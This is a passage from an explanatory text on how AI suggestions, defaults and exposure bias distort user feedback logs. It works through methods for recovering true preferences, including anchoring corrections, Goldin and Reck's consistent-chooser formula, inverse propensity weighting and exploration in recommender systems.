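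In the rating experiments, answers to the same item varied by about one star. With that much variation and suggestions three stars apart, estimating k to within 0.1 either way takes about 90 people in each group. The sitcom experiment had about 30 per group, so its estimate of 0.23 is compatible with values from roughly 0.07 to 0.40. Small random changes to real suggestions would annoy users less than wildly wrong suggestions, but they require many more answers, because halving the gap between suggestions quadruples the number of people needed.

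Another option is to record the person's own value first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project in which people and language models label texts in several languages, reveals the model's output only after the annotator has made an initial judgement. If the annotator can then revise that judgement, the size of the revision gives k for that person and item. This estimate may be too low, since people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

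### Subtracting the pull

Once k is known, the correction is simple arithmetic. Suppose a viewer's own value is 3, the suggestion is 4 and k is 0.4. The answer is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The system was wrong by a full star, but the log shows an error of only 0.6. In general the visible error is (1 − k) times the real one, which is why GPT-4's score improved so much when people labelled with its help. To recover the viewer's own value, subtract the suggestion's share and divide by what remains:

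(3.4 − 0.4 × 4) / 0.6 = (3.4 − 1.6) / 0.6 = 3

This correction works only if 0.4 is the right k for this viewer and this film. An answer of 3.4 could also come from someone with a k of 0 whose own value is 3.4, or from someone with a k of 0.7 whose own value is 2, and the correction would wrongly give 3 for both.

People do seem to differ this much. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the change to the prediction and the person's rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals. Each person rated so many jokes that chance can't explain a range this wide. Some people followed the predictions closely, while others apparently ignored them.

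Errors in k sometimes cancel when many answers are averaged. If half the viewers have a k of 0, half have a k of 0.8, and all privately value the film at 3, the corrected answers are 2.33 and 3.67, which average 3. But the errors don't cancel if easily swayed people also have different tastes. Suppose the swayable half privately value the film at 2. The answers are 3 and 3.6, and after correction they average 2.83, while the true average is 2.5.

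Correcting with the wrong k for a topic can be worse than not correcting at all. For example, the k from jokes is 0.35, but the second experiment found 0.17 for television. A television viewer whose own value is 3 and who sees a suggestion of 4 answers 3.17. Correcting that answer with the k from jokes gives (3.17 − 1.4) / 0.65 = 2.72, which is 0.28 too low, while the uncorrected answer was 0.17 too high.

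Some answers show that the value used for k must be wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, a viewer with a k of 0.4 who sees a suggestion of 4 can't answer below 2.2, even if they hate the film. A viewer who answers 1.5 must therefore have a k below 0.4.

The joke data raise a further doubt, because ratings clustered less tightly around the predictions than they should if everyone moves 35% of the way. When people saw no prediction, their ratings varied around the system's forecast with a standard deviation of 1.07 stars. Showing them the unaltered prediction should have reduced this to about 0.70, but it was 0.97. Perhaps people with firm views ignored the predictions, or perhaps much of the variation is random noise that enters after the pull has acted. If it is noise, dividing by 0.65 to correct for the pull increases it by about half.

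### Discounting suspect answers instead

A developer who doesn't know k could give less weight to answers that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with b, the number in the logistic choice model that measures how reliably people act on their preferences. Training usually uses one b for every answer. Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability D that bias influenced an answer, and then set

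b = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(c − D)))

where c is the level of suspicion at which an answer loses half its weight and m controls how sharply the weight falls. With c at 0.5 and m at 10, an answer with a D of 0.1 gets a b of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02, so it has almost no influence on the reward model.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke errors such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. They simulated biased annotators, rather than recruiting people, by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. On the larger of their two datasets, a small language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Training with a fixed b reduced that to 1.8%, while training with a variable b raised it to 67.6%.

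In the simulation, with three biased answers to each correct one, the reward model learns to favour the correct answer only if that answer's b is more than three times the b of the biased ones. So the method depends on a judge that can recognise bias. Compared with the fixed b, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

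Down-weighting works when some answers are sound and a judge can tell which. It doesn't help when a suggestion has shifted all the answers. If a thousand viewers see a suggested 4 and all answer 3.4, any weighted average is still 3.4. Lowering b treats an answer as noisy, but an anchored answer may be precise and shifted in a known direction. Subtracting the shift corrects for this.

A judge would also probably struggle to tell whether a sitcom rating of 3.4 was biased. The test questions had correct answers, so a judge could spot bias by recognising a wrong one, but a person's rating of a sitcom has no correct answer to compare it with. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people said risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret answers only where decades of psychology have shown that people make less rational choices. That defence is reasonable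 for errors in judging probability but much weaker for matters of taste.

Subtraction therefore works better for ratings, provided the designer can randomise and can estimate k separately for different topics and kinds of people.

### When following the suggestion is reasonable

Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that following advice is often sensible, so a suggestion's pull need not be a distortion. He criticizes two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the second experiment, its real accuracy was about 60%. When the AI was wrong, participants who had its advice did worse than those who didn't, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias.

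Collins points out that the participants had good reason to trust the AI, and that its advice helped them when it was right. Avoiding the harm would have meant ignoring the advice altogether. He adds that in most statistical tasks people adjust the machine's answer too much and would do better to stay closer to it.

We can work out how much weight a rational person should give a suggestion. Suppose a viewer is unsure how much they liked a film. Their own impression is right on average but has an error with variance V_own, and the suggestion has an independent error with variance V_sug. If they blend the two with weight k on the suggestion, the variance of the result is

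(1 − k)² V_own + k² V_sug

This is smallest when k × V_sug = (1 − k) × V_own, which gives

k = V_own / (V_own + V_sug)

People should ignore the suggestion if they are certain of their own view, and move halfway toward it if their own impression is as unreliable as the suggestion. If V_own is 2 and V_sug is 3, the rational k is 0.4, so the viewer who moved from 3 to 3.4 may not have made a mistake.

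The formula also gives a way to test Collins's objection. In the joke experiment, the standard deviation of 1.07 stars between unprompted ratings and predictions combines both errors. For a k of 0.35 to be rational, the person's own error must have been about √0.35 × 1.07 = 0.63 stars. People would have to be unsure by more than half a star about how much they liked a joke they had just read, which seems high, though not absurd on a scale marked in half-stars. Researchers could have people rate the same jokes twice, some weeks apart, without predictions. If the two ratings typically differed by much less than 0.9 stars, the pull was stronger than was rational.

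There is evidence both for anchoring and for people treating suggestions as information. The number on the wheel of fortune had nothing to do with Africa, so following it was an error. Tentative predictions had a smaller effect, as we would expect if people treat predictions as information, though that result is shaky. The annotators who followed GPT-4 were new to a complicated set of labels and may have thought that GPT-4 understood the labels better than they did. Most of the pull in everyday products is probably a response to information, with some true anchoring as well, but nobody has measured the proportions.

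Whether a suggestion is good advice or an arbitrary number matters a great deal for the person, because only good advice helps them. It matters much less for a system that learns from the answers, because even a perfectly rational answer incorporates the suggestion, which the system already had.

The rational viewer with a k of 0.4 gives their own impression of 3 a weight of 3 and the suggestion of 4 a weight of 2, because the weights are inversely proportional to the variances. The viewer answers with the best estimate, (3 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 3.4. If the system treats that answer as independent evidence and combines it with its own prediction, it gives the answer a weight of 5 and the prediction a weight of 2, and arrives at (5 × 3.4 + 2 × 4) / 7 = 3.57. This counts the prediction twice, which makes the estimate too high and the system overconfident. To learn from the viewer, the system needs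 their own impression of 3, so it has to subtract the suggestion's pull whether or not the viewer was biased.

Adding more viewers doesn't solve the problem. People's independent errors normally cancel out in a large sample, but if everyone has seen the same suggestion, its error affects every answer. A million rational viewers whose private answers average 3 will still average 3.4 after seeing a suggested 4. A majority vote among annotators has the same weakness. When Schroeder and colleagues had five people work alone, all five endorsed only 8% of GPT-4's labels, but that rose to 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. Five matching answers usually count as strong evidence, but here part of the agreement came from the model.

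## Separating what people want from the pull of the default

A date or a star rating can move part of the way towards a suggestion, so we can measure the pull as a distance. But many reactions are all or nothing. If Ruth's assistant drafts a formal reply, she sends either a formal reply or an informal one, so we measure the pull by how many people switch to the suggested style.

In these cases the suggestion acts as a default, although, unlike a default pension plan, it takes effect only when Ruth presses send.

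### Why people stay with a default

Effort is one of three causes of the default's pull that psychologists propose. Another is implied advice, since Ruth may assume the assistant drafted a formal reply because the occasion calls for one. The third is loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Once a draft is on the screen, Ruth may treat it as something she already has and judge any alternative by what she would give up.

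Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, looked for all three in 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out choices, covering 73,675 people. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design involved each cause. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like advice or like the status quo, though the status quo result was borderline in a stricter analysis. Effort made no measurable difference, possibly because the studies hardly varied it. None resembled the change in Chile, where people once opted out of organ donation by ticking a box but later needed a notarised statement.

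Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied the effort needed to reject a figure. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants were told that the figures came from an AI, though the researchers had chosen them so that they could control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

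People who had to supply corrections accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was therefore no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people accept more figures, right or wrong, as a stronger pull toward the default would. Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak, but it is a problem for a company that trains on acceptances, because the company can raise its acceptance rate by making rejection more tedious.

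The experiment also varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75. Neither had a clear effect. People's attitudes mattered more, as those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the study shows how effort changes the pull of a suggestion but not the total size of that pull.

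### How large the effect is

Pension enrolment is the classic example of a default's pull. Until April 1998, new employees at a large American health-care and insurance firm had to sign up to join its pension plan. From then on, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. Goldin and Reck (2018) report in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that 49.1% of employees joined under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one.

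In the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. In studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option.

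These averages could be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They advise caution, though, since one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

In 2022, researchers disagreed over how well nudges work in general. Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. Mertens and colleagues had found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations across 447 published effects. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for unpublished studies and got 0.04. For the category of nudges that includes defaults, the correction reduced the average from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. *No reason to expect large and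 consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used another correction method and got an average of −0.01 for all nudges.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that these corrections assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a symmetrical spread centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The data fit equally well if most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones, in which case few results are missing. This is a good objection. The post's further point, that the positive effects average between 0.26 and 0.44 even in the critics' own models, is less persuasive. Positive effects always have a positive average, even if half of all nudges backfire, and a designer doesn't know in advance which half a new nudge will fall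 into.

For defaults alone, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average effect of 0.58, but this comes from only 14 results, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably have an effect on average, but its size is uncertain. A company with acceptance data can measure the effect in its own product by varying what it suggests.

### What people reveal by going against a suggestion

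Goldin and Reck developed a way to estimate preferences from such data. Suppose a mail assistant randomly drafts either a formal or an informal reply for each user. 80% of users send a formal reply when the draft is formal, and 30% do when it is informal.

The style of the draft is a frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that changes what people choose but not what they want. A consistent chooser is someone who would send the same kind of reply whichever one the assistant suggested. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

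- The suggestion doesn't change what anyone wants. They call this frame separability. It would fail if a year of formal drafts had given Ruth a taste for formality.
- Which suggestion people get is unrelated to how they would respond to either one (frame exogeneity). Random choice guarantees this. An ordinary assistant breaks it by drafting formal replies to formal emails.
- Consistent choosers want what they choose (the consistency principle).
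- Suggesting an option never puts anyone off it (frame monotonicity).

Suppose a user sees an informal draft and sends a formal reply. If suggesting a formal reply never puts anyone off sending one, this user would also have sent a formal reply after seeing a formal draft. The user is therefore a consistent chooser, and because consistent choosers want what they choose, this user wants to be formal. People who go along with a suggestion reveal much less, because they might have wanted that reply anyway or might send whatever the assistant drafts.

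Among users who saw an informal draft, 30% sent a formal reply instead, and among those who saw a formal draft, 20% sent an informal one. Because the assistant chose which draft to show at random, each group is representative of all users. So 30% of users would send a formal reply either way, 20% would send an informal reply either way, and the remaining 50% follow the suggestion. Half of the users are therefore consistent choosers, and 60% of them (30 out of every 50) prefer formal replies.

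In general, let Y(1) be the share who choose an option when the system suggests it and Y(0) the share who choose it when the system suggests the alternative. Then

share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

which here is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The denominator is the share of people who are consistent choosers.

The formula doesn't measure what the other half, the followers, want. The share of all users who prefer formal replies could be anywhere from 30%, if every follower prefers informal ones, to 80%, if every follower prefers formal ones.

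The raw log could show almost anything in that range. If the system suggests a formal reply 90% of the time, the share of formal replies in the log is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

If the system suggests a formal reply 10% of the time, the same users send 35% formal replies. Even an equal mix of suggestions gives 55% rather than 60%, because the followers split evenly and pull the average towards 50%. The analyst can still calculate the 80% and the 30% separately from a log with 90% formal suggestions, as long as the system chose each suggestion at random and recorded it.

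Of every 80 people who send a formal reply after seeing a formal draft, 30 would have sent one anyway and 50 were following the suggestion. If a training procedure treats all 80 replies as evidence that people prefer formality, most of that evidence reflects the draft's influence.

The logistic response model gives a slightly different answer. If the pull is equally strong for both drafts, the model implies that 57% of replies would be formal without it. The model assumes that users are alike and somewhat erratic, whereas Goldin and Reck assume that users are of different kinds and each behave predictably. Data with only one choice per person can't show which assumption is right.

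The estimate is also less precise when few users are consistent choosers. An experiment that shows each draft to 1,000 users would estimate the 60% to within about 4 percentage points, according to the formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018). If only 10% of users were consistent choosers, the margin of error would be about 9 points.

The appendix extends the method to choices with more than two options, provided they have a natural order. For ratings from 1 to 5, the analyst compares a rating of 1 with anything higher, then 1 or 2 with anything higher, and so on. Whole emails have no such order, so somebody has to sort them first and decide whether a formal draft that Ruth has made more casual still counts as formal.

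### Contrarians

Some people may reject a suggestion because it is a suggestion. Suppose 10% of users always send the opposite of what the assistant drafts, 20% always send formal replies, 10% always send informal ones and 60% follow the suggestion. The log would still show 80% and 30%, and the formula would still give 60%, but the correct share among the consistent choosers is 20 out of 30, or 67%.

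The formula counts contrarians as consistent choosers. Because the drafts are chosen at random, about as many contrarians appear to prefer formal writing as informal, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. The estimate here is above 50%, so the true figure for consistent choosers is at least that high. Contrarians add more uncertainty to the estimate for the whole population. If we don't assume that nobody is a contrarian, its range widens from 30–80% to 10–100%.

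Most people could even choose one option under both suggestions while most people prefer the other. If 70% of users sent formal replies after a formal draft and 60% did so after an informal one, the share who prefer formality could be as low as 30%. That would require 30% of users to be contrarians, which seems unlikely for the tone of an email.

Goldin and Reck suggest looking for any group of people who choose an option less often when it is the default. They found none in the pension data, where automatic enrolment raised participation in every group. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a group could include a few people who go against the default, outnumbered by those who follow it.

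### Suggestions that carry information

Implied advice is a more serious problem for a mail assistant. As with star ratings, following a suggestion can be sensible. For instance, Ruth might not remember how formal she usually is with a client, while the assistant has access to their old emails. Frame separability then fails, because the suggestion has changed which reply she wants to send.

Choosing the draft at random doesn't prevent this, since Ruth doesn't know that the choice was random. Telling her would stop her from taking the draft as advice, but she might then pay less attention to the drafts. The estimate for consistent choosers still holds, because they want the same kind of reply whatever the assistant seems to recommend. But the followers' preference depends on what they have just learned, so it no longer makes sense to ask what share of them "really" prefer formal replies.

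Goldin and Reck doubt that advice explains much of the pension result. The firm's automatic contribution was 3% of salary, and employees who had not been automatically enrolled didn't move their own contributions towards 3%, as they might have if they had taken the default as the firm's recommendation. The firm also added 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary, which was already a strong hint to save more than 3%. Users could more plausibly take a mail assistant's suggestion as advice, because the assistant has read the conversation.

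### When the easily swayed want something different

For the pension plan, 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and the formula gives the share of those who wanted to enrol as 0.491 / (0.491 + 1 − 0.859) = 77.7%. The 77.7% figure applies to all employees only if susceptibility to the default is unrelated to preference.

In this firm, choosing consistently and wanting to enrol seem to have been related. Goldin and Reck divided employees by pay, age, sex and race, and groups with more consistent choosers also had more people who wanted to enrol. Employees who earned more than $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent choosers than those who earned less than $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely to want the pension. The followers came disproportionately from groups that were less keen to enrol, so 77.7% is probably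 too high for the whole workforce.

Another possible explanation for the lower-paid groups is that some of these employees would have liked to save but were too impatient to do so under either policy. The method would count them as consistent choosers who didn't want a pension, because it can't detect a mistake that people make whichever option is the default. However, employees kept the firm's contributions only if they stayed for two years. Across groups, the estimated share who wanted to enrol rose with the share still at the firm two years later, which accounted for over 90% of the variation. Many of those who declined may therefore have correctly expected to leave.

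Email could have a similar pattern. People who prefer formal replies may care a great deal about formality, while people who prefer informal ones may send whatever the default is. If only 30% of the followers prefer formal replies, the share of all users who prefer them is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%. Most users would then prefer informal replies, even though most consistent choosers prefer formal ones.

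### From consistent choosers to everyone

One remedy is to group people by observable traits, apply the formula within each group, and average the results, weighted by group size. Suppose half of the mail assistant's users are lawyers and half are engineers.

| | Formal replies when the draft is formal | Formal replies when the draft is informal | Consistent choosers | Share of consistent choosers who prefer formal |
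|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 82.5% | 52.5% | 70% | 75% |
| Engineers | 77.5% | 7.5% | 30% | 25% |
| All users | 80% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

The bottom row, the original example, gives 60% because most of the consistent choosers are lawyers. But lawyers are only half of the users, so the matched estimate is halfway between 75% and 25%, or 50%. This estimate is right if, within each profession, the followers want the same things as the consistent choosers. If engineers who like informality are also the ones who don't bother to change a draft, 50% is still too high.

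When observed traits don't explain enough, Goldin and Reck propose using a "decision quality instrument", something that changes how susceptible people are to the default but not what they want, such as time pressure or the number of steps it takes to opt out. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, offer evidence that time pressure could work. Across four experiments and four pilot studies, defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. Requiring people to type in corrections, as Beck and colleagues did in their experiment, might also qualify, although its effect was small.

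For the mail assistant, suppose a random half of users get a button that switches the draft between formal and informal. Of the users with the button, 70% send a formal reply when the assistant suggests one, and 35% do when it suggests an informal one. Consistent choosers now make up 65% of users (35% formal and 30% informal) rather than 50%. The increase of 15 percentage points consists of 5 points who choose formal and 10 who choose informal. So a third of the people who became consistent choosers because of the button prefer formal replies, compared with 60% of those who were consistent choosers without it.

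The button also narrows the possible range for all users, from 30%–80% to 35%–70%. To get a single figure, the analyst has to extrapolate. The share of consistent choosers who prefer formality fell from 60% to 54% as consistent choosers grew from 50% to 65% of users. If that trend continued in a straight line until everyone was a consistent chooser, 39% of all users would prefer formal replies. That is a long way to extend a line through two points, and testing several buttons or time limits of different strengths would give a better idea of the trend's shape.

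The button must not change what people want or make them more susceptible to the default. A button labelled "Make this more professional" would probably fail, since it hints at which style is better.

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these methods can report just the range of possible answers. Goldin and Reck show how the answer for all employees in the pension data depends on the analyst's assumptions.

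| Assumptions | Share of all employees who want to enrol |
|---|---|
| The four assumptions without the one that rules out contrarians | at least 35.0% |
| All four assumptions | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and consistent choosers are at least as keen to enrol as followers | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and followers want the same as consistent choosers | 77.7% |
| All four, and followers want the same as consistent choosers with the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
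| All four, and people follow the default when they care too little to opt out | 69.2% |

The single figures all imply that a clear majority wanted the pension. They differ much more for the followers, the people whose enrolment depended on the firm's policy. Matching implies that 70.9% of them wanted to enrol, while the model in which people follow the default because they don't care enough gives 56.1%. The difference matters to a firm choosing a default for the followers' benefit, but Goldin and Reck's data can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

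### Using only choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel proposed a stricter rule in 2009. As Goldin and Reck describe it, an analyst should infer a person's preferences only from choices they make consistently. Under this rule, we can conclude that Ruth prefers formality if she sends a formal reply whichever draft she sees, but we can't infer her preference if her reply depends on the draft.

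The rule needs fewer assumptions, but the analyst has to see how the same person chooses under each frame. That is hard with a pension plan, which an employee usually joins only once. It would be easier for a mail assistant, which drafts replies for Ruth every day and could vary their style. But no two emails are the same, and Goldin and Reck cite evidence that the order in which people see the frames can affect their choices.

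If we could observe every user of the mail assistant under both suggestions, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would classify 30% as preferring formal replies and 20% as preferring informal ones, and would leave the other 50% unclassified. Goldin and Reck's method finds the same three shares from only one observation of each person, but it requires assuming that there are no contrarians. It also identifies which group a person belongs to only if they went against the suggestion they saw.

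Goldin and Reck mainly object that the stricter rule provides no information about the followers, the only people whose replies depend on what the assistant suggests. A defender of the rule could answer that people who send whatever is in front of them may have no preference about formality. Goldin and Reck accept that, if so, their formula completes the analysis, and the 60% is the only preference in the data that counts.

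But people who follow a suggestion may also have a preference and be too busy to act on it. The switch button helps distinguish them from people who don't care. If a tenth of users follow a formal suggestion without the button but use the button to send an informal reply once they have it, they weren't indifferent, since someone who doesn't care has no reason to press it.

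## Correcting for what the system chose to show

Goldin and Reck's method works best when the assistant picks each suggestion at random. Real assistants suggest what they expect people to accept, so their logs contain few reactions to anything else. This exposure bias is why Ruth's log had no reaction to a draft that declined.

Suppose a mail assistant can draft a reply that offers a phone call. One month its users receive 500 work messages and 500 family messages. A call suits them for 20% of the work messages and 80% of the family messages, or 50% overall. The assistant has learned that calls suit family messages more often, so it drafts one for 90% of family messages and only 10% of work messages. For now, ignore the effects of defaults and anchors and assume users accept the draft exactly when a call suits them.

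| | Messages | Drafts offering a call | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Family | 500 | 450 | 360 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 370 |

Users accepted 370 of the 500 drafts that offered a call, a raw acceptance rate of 74%, though a call suits them only half the time. Every acceptance in the log is sincere. The rate is too high because family messages account for nine-tenths of those drafts but only half of the mail.

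### Weighting each answer

The usual correction relies on the propensity, which is the probability that the system showed a given suggestion in a given situation. Here it is 0.1 for work messages and 0.9 for family messages. Statisticians have long used propensities to correct surveys and medical studies, and Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied them to recommender systems. Their method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each answer by its propensity:

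estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

N is the number of all cases, including those in which the system didn't show the suggestion. The sum covers only the cases in which it did. For each of these, y is 1 if the person accepted and 0 if not, and p is the propensity. For the phone calls, this gives

(10/0.1 + 360/0.9) / 1000 = (100 + 400) / 1000 = 50%

An acceptance at work counts ten times because the assistant drafted a call for only one work message in ten. The method is right on average because a case with value y enters the sum with probability p and then contributes y/p, so its average contribution is p × y/p = y.

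This requires every propensity to be above zero and recorded correctly. If the assistant drafted calls for 20% of work messages but logged the propensity as 10%, about 20 acceptances at work would each be counted ten times, and the estimate would be 60%. The formula also assumes that y is fixed for each case, so a person's reaction to one suggestion must not depend on what else the system showed them.

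A company can use the same idea to test a new version of a system on an old log. It multiplies each answer by the new version's propensity and divides by the old version's. If the new version would draft calls for 20% of work messages and keep the old rate for family messages, each work answer counts twice and each family answer once. The company can then predict 380 acceptances from 550 drafts, or 69%, before anyone has used the new version. Cursor avoids this step by collecting fresh reactions to every version of Tab.

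Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on film ratings. They used a model to fill in the ratings that 944 people had never given, which gave them a complete set of "true" ratings, and then hid 95% of the set, hiding low ratings more often. They compared two faulty predictors. One predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the other predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films. The average error was 0.102 stars for the first predictor and 0.026 for the second. But the unweighted average error on the visible ratings was 0.011 for the first and 0.173 for the second, which made the worse predictor look far better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

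Schnabel and colleagues also used ratings from real people. Yahoo had ratings of songs that 15,400 users picked for themselves, and 5,400 of those users had also rated ten songs picked at random. The researchers trained a model on the self-selected ratings and tested it on the random ones. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test, 290 people rated coats in a mock online shop, and weighting cut the error only from 1.20 to 1.09.

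In both of these tests people chose what to rate, so nobody had recorded the propensities and the researchers had to estimate them. For Yahoo, they did so with the help of 5% of the random ratings, but most companies don't have any random ratings. A system that makes its own random choices can avoid this estimation by saving the probability of each choice when it chooses.

Weighting is harder when the system writes text. A language model can produce billions of different drafts, so each exact wording has a tiny probability and the weights for whole drafts would be enormous. The designer has to group drafts into kinds, such as those that offer a call and those that don't, and weight by the probability of each kind. The weights then correct only for differences between the kinds.

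### The cost in precision

Ten acceptances at work are weighted as a hundred, so chance has a large effect on the estimate. If three more users happened to accept a call at work, the estimate would rise by three percentage points. Its standard error is about 3 points, but would have been about 2 with the same 500 drafts if the assistant had drafted calls for half the messages of each kind.

The problem grows quickly as propensities fall. Suppose the assistant drafts a call for only 1% of work messages. It makes about five such drafts, and on average one is accepted. Each acceptance counts a hundred times, so the estimate will be about 40% with no acceptances at work, 50% with one, and 60% with two. There will be none more than a third of the time. The standard error is now 10 points.

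Engineers often limit the weights to reduce this noise. If they treat the 1% as 5%, an acceptance at work counts 20 times instead of 100, and the standard error falls to about 2 points. But the average estimate also falls, from 50% to 42%, because the limit gives less influence to the kind of message the log already underrepresents.

When the share of cases in which the suggestion actually appeared is known, it is better to use that share than the intended propensity. Suppose the assistant meant to draft calls for 10% of work messages but by chance drafted 60 instead of 50, and users accepted 12. The estimate is 52% with the intended propensity of 0.10 and 50% with the actual share of 0.12. This helps explain an odd result in *Recommendations as Treatments*, where estimated propensities sometimes worked better than the true ones.

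### Suggestions that never appear

With a display threshold of 25%, as in Cursor's illustration, the mail assistant would draft calls for all the family messages and none of the work messages. The log would contain 500 drafts and 400 acceptances. No weighting could make it represent work messages, because it would contain no reactions to drafts for them.

The formula would give 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, because it counts every unseen case as a zero. Given the log, the true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if a call never suits anyone at work, to 90%, if it always does. A log a thousand times as long would not narrow this range. If users' colleagues came to prefer calls, the log wouldn't change, so the assistant could never discover that its threshold now hides a useful suggestion.

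Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that this can lead a system to choose badly even with unlimited data. A suggestion that the system has never shown contributes nothing to the estimate, so it scores zero, which may be a good score. Under the reward in Cursor's illustration (0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection), a suggestion that people accept 20% of the time earns −0.05 on average. A suggestion that was never shown therefore looks better, even if everyone would reject it.

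Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies. The system can use only options that appear in the log, but then the assistant will never suggest a call at work, even when it would be a good idea. It can predict reactions to unseen options from reactions to similar ones, but this works only if the predictions are accurate, and here it would mean guessing how colleagues would react from how families did. Or it can limit how often a new version may choose unseen options, which Sachdeva and colleagues found particularly effective and computationally efficient. This limit reduces the harm from not knowing how people would react to a suggestion, but finding out still requires showing it to them.

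### Showing suggestions in order to learn

Exploration means showing some suggestions to learn how people react to them, even though the system doesn't expect them to be the best. If the system chooses at random and records the probabilities, the reactions can be weighted.

This exploration gives users worse suggestions. Suppose the assistant drafts a call for a random 10% of work messages, making 50 drafts, and users reject 40 of them. The estimate of how often a call suits them at work still has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Halving that error would take 200 drafts, 160 of them unwanted at the same rejection rate. By Cursor's illustrative reward, though, the 50 drafts lower the total by only 2.5 points, about what three or four accepted suggestions earn. If users rejected all 50, the total would fall by 12.5 points. Exploration lowers the reward least for suggestions just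 below the threshold, where a small error in the prediction would also change the decision.

Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, limit exploration to the options that the log doesn't cover and rely on the existing data for everything else. In the threshold example, that would mean experimenting with calls at work but not with family messages.

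Some companies have explored on a large scale by showing suggestions at random. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) describes how ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop, spent seven days showing visitors three items picked at random from 80. The data cover 1,374,327 visitors. Random display is tolerable for clothes because a poor suggestion wastes only a glance, but it would be much less tolerable for a coding agent to propose random commands.

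The benefits of exploration are harder to measure than the costs. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a short-video platform with billions of users in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. They explain that showing uncertain content often reduces engagement in the short term, while the gains take months to appear. An ordinary experiment, which randomly divides users into two groups, misses part of the gain because both groups share the same videos. Once exploration in one group has revealed a good video, the system can recommend it to the other group too.

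Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos between the groups too. One group's feed reserved some places for new and little-watched videos, and each video was eligible for these places until it had received a set number of positive reactions. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group passed high popularity thresholds, which ranged from ten thousand to ten million positive reactions. This is good evidence from real users that the usual system was failing to show videos people would like.

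*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a related difficulty. When a company tries a new recommender on a small share of users, most of the data still come from people using the old one. The experiment then measures how the new system performs in conditions the old system created, and this typically favours the old one. A company could therefore reject a good correction for exposure bias.

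A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests that a single exposure can affect behavior for weeks. The platform wanted people to go to bed earlier, so celebrities recorded videos reminding viewers to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted these videos in the feeds of a random tenth of users between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group that week, and still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost ended.

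Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration". In their explanation, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and never collected the reactions that would have corrected the estimate. The reminders supplied those reactions, and the recommender changed what it showed afterwards.

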